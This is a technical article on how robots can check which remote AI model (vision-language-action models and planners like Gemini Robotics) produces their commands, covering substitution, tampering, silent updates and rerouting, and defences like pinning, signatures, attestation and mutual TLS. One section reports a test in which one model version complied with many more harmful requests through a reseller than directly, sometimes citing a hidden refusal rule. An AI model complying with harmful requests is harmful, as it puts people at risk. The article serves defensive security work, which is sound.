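# How a robot can verify which remote AI model is sending its outputs

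## What lies between a robot and its remote model

Many robots get their decisions from a neural network that runs on someone else's computer. The robot sends camera images, joint readings and a written instruction over a network, and the remote computer sends back a plan or a set of movements. The neural network is commonly a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. An operator who tests such a robot before putting it to work tests it with one particular model. Once the robot is in use, it or its operator needs a way to tell, before the robot moves, whether an answer came from the model that passed those tests.

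Operators accept remote models mostly because good models are large. In *VLA Handover*, Nishio (2026) measured success rates on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with many steps. SmolVLA, which fits on a robot's own computer, succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 93.2% for π0.5, a much larger VLA running on a server. According to LiveKit's *Remote inference* guide, a whole fleet can also share the same machines, and developers can update the model without reflashing the robots. But anyone else who reaches the server can also change how a robot behaves without touching it, and nothing on the robot looks different afterwards.

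### One request, from camera to motor

The public software openpi, which runs the π0 family of VLAs, shows the simplest path from a robot to its remote model. A program on the robot shrinks the camera images to 224 by 224 pixels, adds the joint readings and the instruction, and sends the data to an address made of a host name and a port number. In openpi's example, the robot's code identifies the remote server only by this address and does not name a model.

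In a laboratory, the address usually points directly to a policy server, a computer that receives a robot's observations and returns actions computed by a model. Commercial services tend to put more machines between the robot and the model. A gateway checks the customer's key and counts usage, and a router picks one of many computers. On that computer, the serving software rescales the joint readings to the range used in training, then computes the actions with the model's weights, its billions of learned numbers. The actions travel back along the same path, and a controller on the robot turns them into motor commands.

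In Nishio's example of such an exchange, the request holds two colour images of 360 by 360 pixels (about 0.78 megabytes uncompressed), eight numbers for the state of the arm, and the instruction. The response holds seven numerical commands for each of 50 time steps. Such a short sequence of future movements, returned in one response, is usually called an action chunk. At 0.05 seconds a step, the chunk covers 2.5 seconds, but the robot requests a new one after every ten steps, so it discards the remaining 40 and acts on a more recent view of the scene. *VLALagBench* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the robot uses five actions out of ten. Computing a chunk took 229 milliseconds on Nishio's server.

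Very little in the reply identifies its origin. In vLLM's implementation of the openpi protocol, the server describes its configuration once, when the robot connects. Every later reply to an observation is a bare array of actions, with no model version or signature. The model's name doesn't reliably identify it either. In vLLM's *DreamZero* example, the name is a start-up setting that whoever launches the server can set to anything. If the server switched models, the robot would receive an array of the same shape as before.

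### Planners and policy servers

Remote models control robots at one of two levels. At the higher level, a planner decides on steps and leaves the movement to another system. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google planner that follows a video feed, breaks a task into steps, and hands each step to a VLA or to the robot's own control software. In a demonstration, it directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* page, the model returns only text, but that text can include function calls, each giving an action and its arguments, such as "navigate" and the name of a waypoint.

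Google's *Robotics with streaming* guide describes a loop in which the robot keeps a session open with the model and uploads at most one camera frame per second. Frames alone do not trigger a response, so the sample code also sends a short text prompt every second to make the model inspect the scene and choose an action. When a function call arrives, ordinary code on the robot runs it and reports the result. The model waits for each movement to finish before it picks another, so new physical commands may arrive only every few seconds.

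A policy server works much closer to the motors and much faster. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (X Square Robot Team, 2026) describes a system that serves VLAs to a production fleet of hundreds of robots, some of which push parcels onto conveyors. One GPU could serve up to 18 robots with one model and 24 with π0.5 while keeping the median response under 150 milliseconds with no failed requests. When the team delayed each delivery of actions by an extra 200 milliseconds, completed parcel output fell by 29.6%. A robot that runs out of queued actions pauses until a new chunk arrives.

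These differences determine which checks are practical. The robot's code can read a function call and refuse a waypoint that is not on its list, whichever model produced the call. An action chunk in Nishio's format is 350 numbers. Software can test them against speed and joint limits, but they do not show the purpose of the motion. A check that adds 200 milliseconds would make little difference to a planner, but on X Square's parcel line it could reduce output by more than a quarter.

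Real installations often combine the two. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can call a VLA as a tool, so one robot may depend on two remote models and need to verify the identity of each. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a robot with an edge server between it and a cloud language model. The server assembles the prompt, sends it to the model, translates the returned plan into commands, and sends them to the robot over a wireless link. The plan therefore crosses two networks before the robot moves. The cloud model may also consult outside services while it composes the plan, and the edge server cannot observe that exchange.

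### Why the weights do not settle the behaviour

The operator tested a served system, meaning everything that shapes a remote model's output, including the weights, their numerical precision, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), the decoding settings, any filters, and the serving software. Changing any of the other parts can change how the robot behaves, even if the weights stay the same.

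Providers often lower a model's precision by quantizing it, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran quantized VLAs through more than 180,000 simulated episodes. Several showed no significant loss on LIBERO, the standard test, but lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points on a version that disturbs things like camera angle and lighting. An operator who re-ran only the standard test would have missed this loss. The damage is easy to see at more extreme settings. In an example from *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026), the full-precision model opens a drawer after 19 calls, while its 2-bit copy still hasn't opened it after 38.

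Image preparation can matter far more than precision. *RawVLA* (2026) changed the tonal contrast of the camera images fed to several VLAs. The success rate of one, Qwen3-OFT, fell from 97.75% to 15.5%, while that of a related model, Qwen3-PI, fell only from 97.65% to 96.5%. Because the effect depends on the model, nobody can assume in advance that a given adjustment is harmless. Image changes are also easy to introduce by accident. The policy server in *VLAgents* (Jülg, Gamal and colleagues, 2026) passes images through shared memory when robot and model share a machine and compresses them when the robot is remote, so a policy tested on the same machine as the robot may receive slightly different pixels when it runs remotely.

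The most obvious way to change a planner's behaviour is through its system prompt. Suppose an operator's prompt includes the line "stop if a person comes within two metres", and a gateway that truncates long prompts cuts that line. The planner no longer has the rule, but the weights are unchanged, so every hash of them still matches.

Settings that look like routine technical details can also change a model's outputs. SGLang, a serving package, can pad instructions to a few fixed lengths so that the GPU can reuse prepared work. Padding moved π0.5's actions by up to 0.096 on the model's normalised scale, so SGLang leaves the option off by default. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) ran one π0.5 checkpoint and got 97.75% success with the chunk setting in its documentation, but 91.25% with the 50-step setting in its configuration file. For another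 model, X-VLA, success ranged from 46.7% to 97.5% across 64 combinations of settings such as image compression, cropping, precision and chunk length.

These figures come from simulation, where researchers can keep other conditions constant. The sizes would differ on a real arm, but the direction is hard to dispute. The same model can also produce different results on different hardware. When Bukhari and colleagues ran byte-identical files on three kinds of GPU, the runs had the same outcome, success or failure, in only 90–99% of episodes, so a different result is weak evidence of a different model.

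Part of this preparation happens on the robot. In openpi, the robot resizes the images and the server normalises the joint readings. A proof from the provider can't cover the steps that run on the robot, so the operator has to keep those steps fixed too.

### Substitution, tampering and silent updates

Substitution means answering some or all requests with a model other than the one named. Tampering means altering a request or response between the robot and the model. A silent update is a change to the served system that the robot's operator does not hear about in time to retest. Substitution and silent updates overlap a little. A 4-bit copy running under the full-precision model's name could count as either, depending on what the provider promised. The distinction still helps because substitution can affect one request in fifty and then stop, whereas an update normally applies to everyone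 from some date on.

Five parties could bring these about, and they differ mainly in how much of the path they control.

A network attacker controls the wires or the wireless link. According to Nagaraja and colleagues, such an attacker can swap a safe plan for a hostile one in transit, replay an old command that was safe when the server first sent it, or corrupt the address lookup so that the robot connects to a rogue model. Their systematic threat analysis shows that the architecture allows these attacks, but does not estimate how often they happen.

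Someone who can edit the robot's configuration can redirect its traffic without any networking skill. If the robot's code identifies the server only by host and port, as in openpi's example, changing one line sends every observation to another server. This person might be an intruder, or a technician who pointed the robot at a test machine and forgot to change it back.

An intermediary is a business or machine that legitimately handles the traffic, such as a gateway, a reseller of model access, or an edge server run by a contractor. It reads and rewrites requests as part of its work. It can also forward them to a cheaper model and keep the difference in price.

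The data-centre operator controls the computer that runs the model. openpi's server loads whatever checkpoint is in the directory named in its start-up command, so a person with administrator rights can replace the files without changing the directory's name.

Finally, the provider itself can change any part of the system it serves, and has ordinary reasons to. Bukhari and colleagues found that quantization cut memory use two- to threefold, and a provider that bills by the robot gains from fitting more robots on each GPU. Most such changes are probably well meant, but the operator's test results still describe the old system. Nagaraja and colleagues note that the cloud service in their analysis gives no cryptographic proof of which response it generated, so after an accident the operator could not show what the model had returned.

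Researchers have paid little attention to this part of the system. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, name model substitution among the risks of cloud inference. In their survey, only 6 of 58 attack records and 2 of 61 defence records concern middleware, networks and external services, the category that includes remote models. They caution that these counts measure research interest, so a little-studied risk may be large or small.

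### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a single word or the 13.5 gibibytes that SGLang read when it loaded π0.5. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches a given hash. A weight commitment is a hash of a model's weight files that fixes their exact contents. Because the robot never holds the files, a server can send it the correct hash and run a different model.

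A digital signature ties a message, *m*, to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, *sk*, which stays secret, and a public key, *pk*, which anyone may have. The signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and *m* has not changed since. The signature does not guarantee that *m* is true, so a provider can sign the sentence "version 3 produced this" and attach it to the output of version 4.

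Verification requires the right public key, which the robot gets from a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular name, such as a web address. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation whose public key the robot already stores. When the robot opens an encrypted connection, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The robot then knows which host it has reached, but not which model runs there.

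An attacker can record a signed command and replay it later. The signature on a command to drive forward will still be valid tomorrow, when a person may be standing in the way. To prevent replay, the robot sends a new random number, called a nonce, with each request and accepts a reply only if the signature covers that number. A recorded reply fails this check because it was signed before the robot generated the new nonce.

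Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing its memory and code. The hardware hashes the software and configuration loaded there, signs this hash (called the measurement), and sends it to a remote party, who compares it with the expected value.

### Which check can catch whom

Six checks build on these parts. With version pinning, the robot requests a fixed model version instead of a name that can later refer to a different one. In mutual authentication, the robot and server each prove that they hold a known secret key when they connect. Attested serving runs the model inside a TEE, and the hardware reports what it loaded. A signed response is a model output with a signature that ties it to a request and a stated model. Recomputation feeds the same input to a trusted copy of the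 model and compares the outputs, so someone independent must have a copy. A behavioural test uses only the outputs to look for statistical signs of a different model, so it is better at detecting large, lasting changes than one altered answer in a thousand.

In the table, "yes" means that a well-built version of the check can catch the problem, though recomputation and behavioural tests may catch it only after the robot has moved. Whether a check catches an intruder who edits the robot's configuration depends almost entirely on where the operator stores the trusted keys and expected values, because the intruder can also change any that are stored in the file they can edit.

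| Cause | Version pinning | Mutual authentication | Attested serving | Signed responses | Recomputation | Behavioural tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network attacker | No | Yes | Yes, if the attested key secures the connection | Yes, with a nonce | Yes | Only lasting redirection |
| Someone who edits the robot's configuration | No | Yes, if the trusted keys are out of reach | Yes, if the expected values are out of reach | Yes, if the trusted keys are out of reach | Yes, if run elsewhere | Large changes, if run elsewhere |
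| Intermediary | Only rerouting it declares | No | Yes, if the connection ends inside the TEE | Yes, if the model's host signs | Yes | Large or lasting changes |
| Data-centre operator | No | No | Yes | Only if the signing key stays inside the TEE | Yes | Large or lasting changes |
| Provider | Only changes it declares | No | Yes, if the measurement covers weights and settings | No, but they leave evidence | Yes, with an independent copy | Large or lasting changes |

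## Version names, pinning and automatic rerouting

The simplest check on a remote model is to request it by an exact name and compare that name with the one that comes back. Comparing two short strings takes the robot far less than a millisecond. How useful the check is depends on what the provider keeps fixed under the name. Providers use several kinds of name, and they intend some of them to refer to different models over time.

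### Kinds of name

A moving alias is a name that the provider redirects to a newer model from time to time. For example, Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, according to the changelog for the Gemini API, the interface through which outside programs call Google's models (Google, 2026). A robot that requested gemini-flash-latest from the start of January to June would have used three different models with no change to its own code.

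Google emails developers two weeks before it changes the model behind such an alias. But in July it clarified that this notice applies to breaking changes, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of edits to Google's documentation. Programmers normally use that term for a change that makes existing requests fail, so a new model that accepts the same requests but sends the robot to a different shelf wouldn't count.

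A model name's format doesn't reliably show whether the name can be switched to a different model. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, lists gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, so the numbered name is the fixed one in that generation. In the next generation, it lists gemini-2.5-flash as an alias for itself. The meaning of "latest" also depends on the service. Google Cloud's aliases always point to the newest stable model, but in January the Gemini API's "-latest" aliases pointed to previews.

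A preview name refers to a model that the provider has opened to customers but has not yet declared stable. Google's robot planners have only preview names, so an operator can't request a stable version. Google's model page lists one each for Gemini Robotics ER 2, its streaming variant, and ER 1.6. The page's "latest update" field isn't much use as a version number, since for ER 1.6 it reads December 2025, four months before the model's release.

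Hosted services come closest to offering a fixed model when they provide a stable or dated identifier. Google Cloud defines a stable model as a publicly released version supported for production use. It announces a retirement date only after the next stable version is out, and it stops giving new customers access a month before that date. OpenAI and Anthropic have put release dates in their identifiers, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07 and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and used the undated forms as aliases.

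Fixed identifiers still expire. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) covers twelve days and includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the shutdowns of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. Announced dates can also change. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list, in an entry of 14 September, the postponement of an image model's retirement from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. This notice came 18 days before the original deadline, when a customer might already have replaced the model.

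Operators can compute the hash of downloaded weights themselves, and anyone can download the weights of some models, such as π0.5. On Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish model files, a repository's owner can replace its contents, so the repository's name is also a moving alias. A developer can instead request a specific commit, which is a saved state of the repository with its own hash, and check the downloaded files against a previously recorded hash.

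If a contractor hosts the model, the robot can check only the model's name, unless attested hardware reports the model's hash. Even a matching hash does not verify settings such as the chunk length.

### What the reply contains

Replies from the Gemini API include a field called modelVersion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies have a field called model, which can be more specific than the request. For example, a program that asks for gpt-5 can get back gpt-5-2025-08-07. An operator who uses an alias can log these fields to see the day the alias switched to a different version. OpenAI's older chat interface has also returned a "system fingerprint", a short code intended to change when the serving configuration does. This code can reflect some changes that the model name doesn't, but a customer can't tell from it what changed.

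Policy servers such as openpi's, which return bare arrays of actions, provide less information about the model. The operator of such a server can add a field containing the checkpoint's hash and the configuration. This field would reveal that a technician had started the server from the wrong directory, as long as the software computes the hash from the files it actually loads.

In all of these systems, the server or a machine in front of it writes the field as ordinary text, so whoever controls that machine determines whether the field is accurate.

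### Sixteen days to retest a robot

Google released Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 on 14 April 2026. The same day, it announced that it would shut down version 1.5 on 30 April, and it did. Operators therefore had both versions available for 16 days. Google released ER 2 on 30 July and scheduled the shutdown of 1.6 for 31 August, which gave operators an overlap of 32 days.

Version 1.6 added the ability to read instruments and changed the model's spatial and physical reasoning. ER 2 added the ability to coordinate several robots. An operator therefore could not assume that a robot would make the same choices after the switch.

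Whether 16 days is enough depends on how small a change the operator needs to detect. Suppose a robot completes 95% of its tasks with the old model and can run 96 five-minute trials in an eight-hour day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 140 trials with each model. One robot can run both sets in three days.

A fall from 95% to 93% is much harder to detect. It takes about 2,200 trials with each model, or 46 days on one robot. The operator would need two robots to finish within 32 days, or three to finish within 16, all starting on the day of release. That leaves no time to fix anything the trials uncover. The trials also measure only the overall success rate, and a rare dangerous mistake would take far more trials to find.

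An operator who already has 2,200 recorded trials with the old model can halve the work. Those trials have to be recorded before the shutdown, because nobody outside Google can run the model afterwards. For a hosted preview model, it makes sense to build a baseline before a successor appears.

ER 1.6 was scheduled to shut down 139 days after its release, so an operator who took a month to approve it would have had less than four months to use it. The changelog has an entry confirming the end of version 1.5 but, as of 13 October, none for 1.6. An operator checking in September whether 1.6 was still available would have had to send it a request.

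Google also changed its advice on how to call the new model after the retesting period ended. On 12 September, Tech Dev Notes recorded that the sample code in Google's streaming guide now waits for the model to finish its turn before sending the next periodic prompt. The guide warns that prompts sent on a timer without this check can interrupt the model's reasoning. Operators who had moved to ER 2 before the August deadline had tested it with the earlier pattern, so they had to test again if they adopted the correction.

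### When the old name still works

After a model is shut down, requests to its old name are supposed to fail. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a retired identifier typically returns a 404 error, the web's standard code for something that does not exist. This interrupts the robot, but the failure is obvious. If the robot's software treats the error as a reason to stop, the robot finishes or abandons its current movement and waits for someone to update it.

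Automatic rerouting means that the provider keeps accepting an old model name but answers with a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both old names belonged to generally available models, which Google describes as stable and ready for production. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been out for 56 days, and its introductory price was due to run until the end of the year.

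More reroutings followed in December. On 2 November, Google announced that requests for gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash would go to newer models from 1 December. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) republishes the announcement, and Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) quotes it. On 1 December, Google announced that requests for gemini-4-argon, which it had released in October as its most capable model, will go to gemini-4-carbon from 15 December.

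The table lists the reroutings in these notices that involve general-purpose models, the kind a developer might use as a robot's planner. The notice period runs from the first announcement in Google's release notes.

| Name requested | Model that answers | From | First announced | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 9 March 2026 | 26 February, as a shutdown | 11 days |
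| gemini-3.7-flash | gemini-3.8-flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October | None |
| gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-3.6-flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October | None |
| gemini-2.5-pro | gemini-3.8-flash | 1 December 2026 | 2 November | 29 days |
| gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 1 December 2026 | 2 November | 29 days |
| gemini-4-argon | gemini-4-carbon | 15 December 2026 | 1 December | 14 days |

Shutting down a model may not produce an error. In March, on the date it had announced for shutting down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google recorded the shutdown and pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A robot programmed to stop when its planner disappeared would have received valid answers from the successor.

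Gateways can have the same effect. Many of them retry a failed request with another provider or model. This keeps a chat service running, but it also means that when a model is shut down, the gateway may reroute the robot's requests instead of letting them fail. An operator who wants the robot to stop in that case has to switch the feature off.

Google's earlier statements about the 2.5 models gave little warning of the December change. Tech Dev Notes recorded on 3 August that Google had removed the models' shutdown dates from its documentation. On 18 September, Google restricted access to customers who had already used the models, but said the models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Google announced the change 45 days later, in November. This didn't break a promise, but an operator who had put off retesting because of the September entry then had only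 29 days to do it.

Rerouting sometimes causes visible errors. According to Google's notice, the replacements for the 2.5 models check function calls differently, replace one setting for the amount of reasoning with another, and no longer accept sampling parameters, which control how random the output is. Firerun reports that some old settings now cause a 400 error, the code for a bad request. So on 1 December, a robot that sends a setting the new model rejects will get an error, but one that requests the same model name without such settings will get a normal reply and act on the output of a model its operator never tested.

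Firerun argues that a silent reroute is worse for developers than a shutdown, because a shutdown is obvious on the first day. This is debatable for chat applications, since most users would probably prefer a slightly different answer to an error message. The argument is much stronger for robots, because an idle robot costs money but its operator knows that something has happened.

The new model may also be a weaker substitute than its higher version number suggests. Requests for gemini-2.5-pro go to a model from the cheaper Flash line, and requests for gemini-2.5-flash go to Flash-Lite. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists the default reasoning level as "minimal" for Flash-Lite and "medium" for 3.6 Flash. A planner that relies on the defaults may start to reason less before choosing a step.

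The change from Argon to Carbon could instead slow the robot down. Google warns that Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, which makes replies slower and more expensive, and it advises developers to review their timeouts. When the planner takes longer to answer, the robot pauses longer between steps, and if the reply misses the timeout, the robot gets no step.

Google's notices cover prices, request formats and migration, but not whether the reply to a rerouted request contains the old model name or the new one. An operator can find out by sending one test request to a name that Google has already rerouted. If the reply contains the new name, the robot can detect such changes by comparing it with the name it requested. Otherwise, the version field won't reveal them, and the operator has to follow the release notes. The bill may also help, since Google charges for the model that answers,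 but only after the robot has moved. It won't help much with Argon and Carbon, whose rates are identical.

Google published all of these changes, so most of them are silent updates only for robots that nobody maintains. There are probably many such robots. Firerun points out that a model name written into a mobile app's code stays there until the user installs an update, and the same is true of a name in a robot's installed software. But the October reroutings were silent updates even for an operator who read every entry in Google's release notes, because the notes first mentioned them on the day they took effect, which left no time to retest.

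### One version string, two behaviours

In all of these cases, the provider announces that it has changed what a name refers to. A name can also cover different behaviour without any announcement. In June 2026, a researcher tested this with gemini-3.1-pro-preview by sending the same 100 harmful requests through both Google's own API and OpenRouter, a gateway that resells access to many companies' models. The two copies of each request went out at the same time, with identical text, system prompt and randomness setting.

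Eleven language models from different companies graded the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. An automatic count of explicit acceptances found 51 requests that the model accepted through OpenRouter and refused through Google, and none that it accepted only through Google. A repeat three days later found 54 and none. The graders' figures are more reliable, because the automatic count could not classify many of Google's replies, which were in ordinary prose, and so exaggerates the gap.

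Chance could explain differences on single requests, since the model's output was random and 36 of the 100 decisions on the OpenRouter route changed between the two runs. Chance doesn't explain the overall gap, because the disagreements split evenly, nine in each direction, when the researcher sent both copies of each request through OpenRouter.

Pinning did not remove the difference between routes. OpenRouter lets customers choose between two routes that it labels as two of Google's services. By the automatic count, the model complied with 27% of requests on one and 2% on the other, yet both returned the same dated version string, ending in 20260219. A robot that checked this string would have accepted both. Behaviour under the string also changed over twelve days, with compliance rates through OpenRouter of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and finally 19%. The later figures come from single runs, so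 they show that behaviour changed but not exactly how.

The researcher could not determine the cause. On one of the two routes, about 15% of the refusals that gave reasons cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the prompt, while none did on the other. Somebody may have added a hidden system prompt, or the model may have invented the rule. The weights could have been identical on both routes. OpenRouter also assigns the route labels itself, and nobody outside the company can see exactly what it forwards.

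This comparison covered one model, one gateway and 100 requests for harmful text rather than robot plans. It doesn't show how common such gaps are, or that a planner would choose different waypoints on the two routes. But it does show that a dated version string doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. A model's refusal threshold also matters to a robot, because an operator may be relying on the planner to reject an instruction that would endanger someone.

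Google's own API did not let operators pin a more specific version. Its replies gave only the undated name, and a request for the dated version returned a 404 error. An operator who tested the model through OpenRouter could not have requested the same version directly from Google. The test record should therefore include the route as well as the model name, and a robot tested through one route needs another test before it uses a different one.

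### What pinning is good for

Pinning is still worth doing. It records which version the operator intends the robot to use, and it removes the most common cause of accidental change, an alias designed to switch to newer versions. If the provider fills in the version field honestly, the robot can also detect a change on the first reply.

The robot gets that last benefit only if it acts on the field's value. Its software can store the exact string returned during testing, compare it with the string in every reply before passing on a command, and stop if the string is different or missing. The stored string should be the returned one, not the requested one, because the two can differ even when nothing is wrong. A log of the route, the settings and the returned string can help investigators after an accident.

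The running cost is small, but the operator has to test again each time the provider retires a model, and the provider sets the schedule. This happened twice in under five months with Google's robot planners. An operator who can't finish testing in time has to either stop the robot or run it on an untested model. Hosting an open model avoids these deadlines, but the operator then has to buy and run the GPUs.

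A version string can't prove which model produced a reply, because the server being checked writes the string itself. An intermediary that substitutes a cheaper model can copy the requested name into the reply. The string would then match on every request, and a robot that relied on it would act on the cheaper model's outputs.

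## Authenticating the robot and the server to each other

A robot that reads a version string has to trust whoever wrote it, so it helps to know who that was. The usual way for the robot and the server to authenticate each other is mutual TLS. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that protects web pages from eavesdropping and tampering on their way to a browser. Usually only the web server has to prove its identity, but in mutual TLS the robot, which takes the browser's place, has to prove its identity too.

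### The handshake

Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, defines the current version of the protocol. Each connection starts with a handshake, an exchange of messages that sets up the keys. When a robot connects to a policy server that requires certificates from both sides, the handshake goes like this:

1. The robot picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ*, where *g* is a public value chosen so that working back from *gᵃ* to *a* would take an impractical amount of computation. It also sends a fresh random number and a list of the encryption methods it supports.
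2. The server picks its own secret number *b* and replies with *gᵇ* and another random number. Both sides can now compute *gᵃᵇ*, but an eavesdropper who has seen only *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* can't. The robot and the server derive encryption keys from this shared value and encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server asks for the robot's certificate and sends its own. It then signs a hash of all the handshake messages so far, and adds a check value that it computes from the same messages and the new keys.
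4. The robot checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate names the host it meant to reach, and that it is valid today. It also verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, and recomputes the check value. If anything fails, it closes the connection.
5. The robot sends its own certificate, signature and check value.
6. The server runs the same kind of checks and looks up what this robot may do.

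The robot and the server prove their identities with signatures, because anyone can copy a certificate. Each signature covers both fresh random numbers, so an attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier handshake. The robot can also use the server's signature to detect an attacker who sits between the two computers and runs a separate key exchange with each. The server signs the messages it received, which differ from the ones the robot sent, so the signature fails when the robot checks it.

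After the handshake, the robot and the server encrypt everything they send, with a different key for each direction. The sender attaches a tag to each message that depends on the key, the contents and the message's position in the sequence. If someone on the network changes, repeats or reorders messages, the tag no longer matches and the receiver closes the connection. This stops an attacker on the wireless link from replacing a plan in transit or replaying an old command.

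TLS sets no limit on how long a message may take, so an attacker who can hold up traffic can make an action chunk arrive intact but two seconds late. The robot needs its own timeout to guard against such delays.

Authenticating and encrypting the connection adds very little delay. The handshake adds one network round trip before the robot can send its first observation, and a robot that keeps its connection open does it only once. An ordinary processor with built-in encryption instructions can encrypt a gigabyte or more per second, so encrypting the 0.78-megabyte request in Nishio's example takes under a millisecond, compared with 229 milliseconds to compute the reply.

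### Where the robot keeps its key

If a robot keeps its private key in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the disk can impersonate the robot from another computer. A security chip makes this much harder because it generates the key pair itself and never outputs the private key. When the robot needs a signature for the handshake, its main processor sends the chip a hash and gets the signature back. An intruder who takes over the running robot can still request signatures, but loses that ability when the operator regains control.

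The robot's list of trusted authorities also needs protection, because an intruder who can add an authority to it can make the robot accept the intruder's own server. The list of permitted server names needs protection too. For example, a technician might point a robot at a test machine and forget to change it back. The company's own authority probably issued the test machine's certificate, so the robot would accept the machine unless the permitted names are stored where the technician's edit doesn't change them.

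A robot can get its identity at the factory. A chip in the robot generates a key pair, and a workstation reads the public key and a signature showing that the chip holds the private one. The manufacturer's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the public key to the robot's serial number. The manufacturer never has a copy of the private key, so nobody can steal it from the factory's records.

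It makes sense for the buyer to use this factory certificate only for enrolment. The robot presents it to the buyer's certificate authority, which issues a second certificate for everyday use, valid for perhaps a few weeks. The robot renews this second certificate before it expires. A robot stored over the winter will miss its renewal, but it can enrol again with the factory certificate if the manufacturer made that certificate valid for long enough.

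When someone steals a robot, the operator can revoke its access by removing it from the server's list of permitted robots. The server also has to close any open connection to that robot and refuse to resume its earlier sessions. TLS 1.3 lets a returning client resume a session for up to seven days by using a key from the earlier connection instead of presenting its certificate.

Revoking a server's certificate is harder because the revocation has to reach every robot. A robot can check with the certificate authority that a certificate is still valid, but it may get no reply. If it connects anyway, an attacker can defeat the check by blocking the request. If it refuses to connect, an outage at the authority stops the whole fleet. Many operators would probably do better with server certificates that last only a few days, since a stolen key is useful only until the certificate expires.

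### Wrong clocks and resold robots

Short-lived certificates make the robot depend on its clock. If the clock's backup battery dies and the robot restarts with the date set to 1 January 1970, every server certificate appears to start in the future, so the robot rejects them all and stands idle. Idling is safe, but someone might get the robot working again by switching off the certificate check, and it would then accept any server.

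A clock that is a few months slow is worse, because nothing visibly breaks, yet the robot will accept an expired certificate whose key somebody has since stolen. Many devices set their clocks from the network without authenticating the response, so an attacker on that network may be able to set the clock back. As a partial defence, the robot can store the latest time it has seen and refuse to set its clock any earlier.

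Resale causes a different problem because the chip is sold with the robot. Unless someone clears the chip, the robot can still log in to the seller's servers. The buyer faces a greater risk, because the robot also still trusts the seller's certificate authority. Anyone who controls that authority could set up a server that the robot would accept commands from.

A proper reset deletes the everyday key and the seller's authority but keeps the factory identity, so the buyer can enrol the robot again. If the manufacturer runs the enrolment service, it must also record the new owner. When the manufacturer has gone out of business, the buyer may have to install new keys by hand, if the robot allows it.

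### API keys

Most providers of hosted models identify customers by an API key, a secret string that the client sends with every request. The server uses the string to look up the account to charge. The key does not authenticate the server to the robot, and a rogue server that receives it can use it at the real service. If the robot uses a private key instead, it sends only signatures and never the key itself.

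Hosted services normally combine an API key with ordinary TLS, in which only the server presents a certificate. If the robot's software checks that certificate properly, it can verify which host it has reached as reliably as it could with mutual TLS. Mutual TLS mainly helps the server identify the robot. If an operator puts one API key on a whole fleet, the server can't distinguish one robot from another, and the operator can shut out a single stolen robot only by replacing the key on all the others. Credential theft is common in cloud computing generally. According to Fortune (2026), 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks cited stolen credentials.

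Even a server that identifies its clients correctly has to limit what each of them can reach. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal wrote an app to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. When the app connected to DJI's servers, about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded. He could watch their camera feeds and generate floor plans of strangers' homes. Certificates on the robots would not have prevented this if the servers still let one owner's app reach other owners' vacuums.

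### What robot software ships with

LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from Hugging Face, splits its software into a client on the robot and a policy server that can run on another machine. The robot keeps moving while the server computes the next action chunk. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* reports that robots complete tasks about twice as fast this way. Trossen Robotics, which makes robot arms, recommends this arrangement for slow VLAs such as π0.5 in its *Async Inference* documentation.

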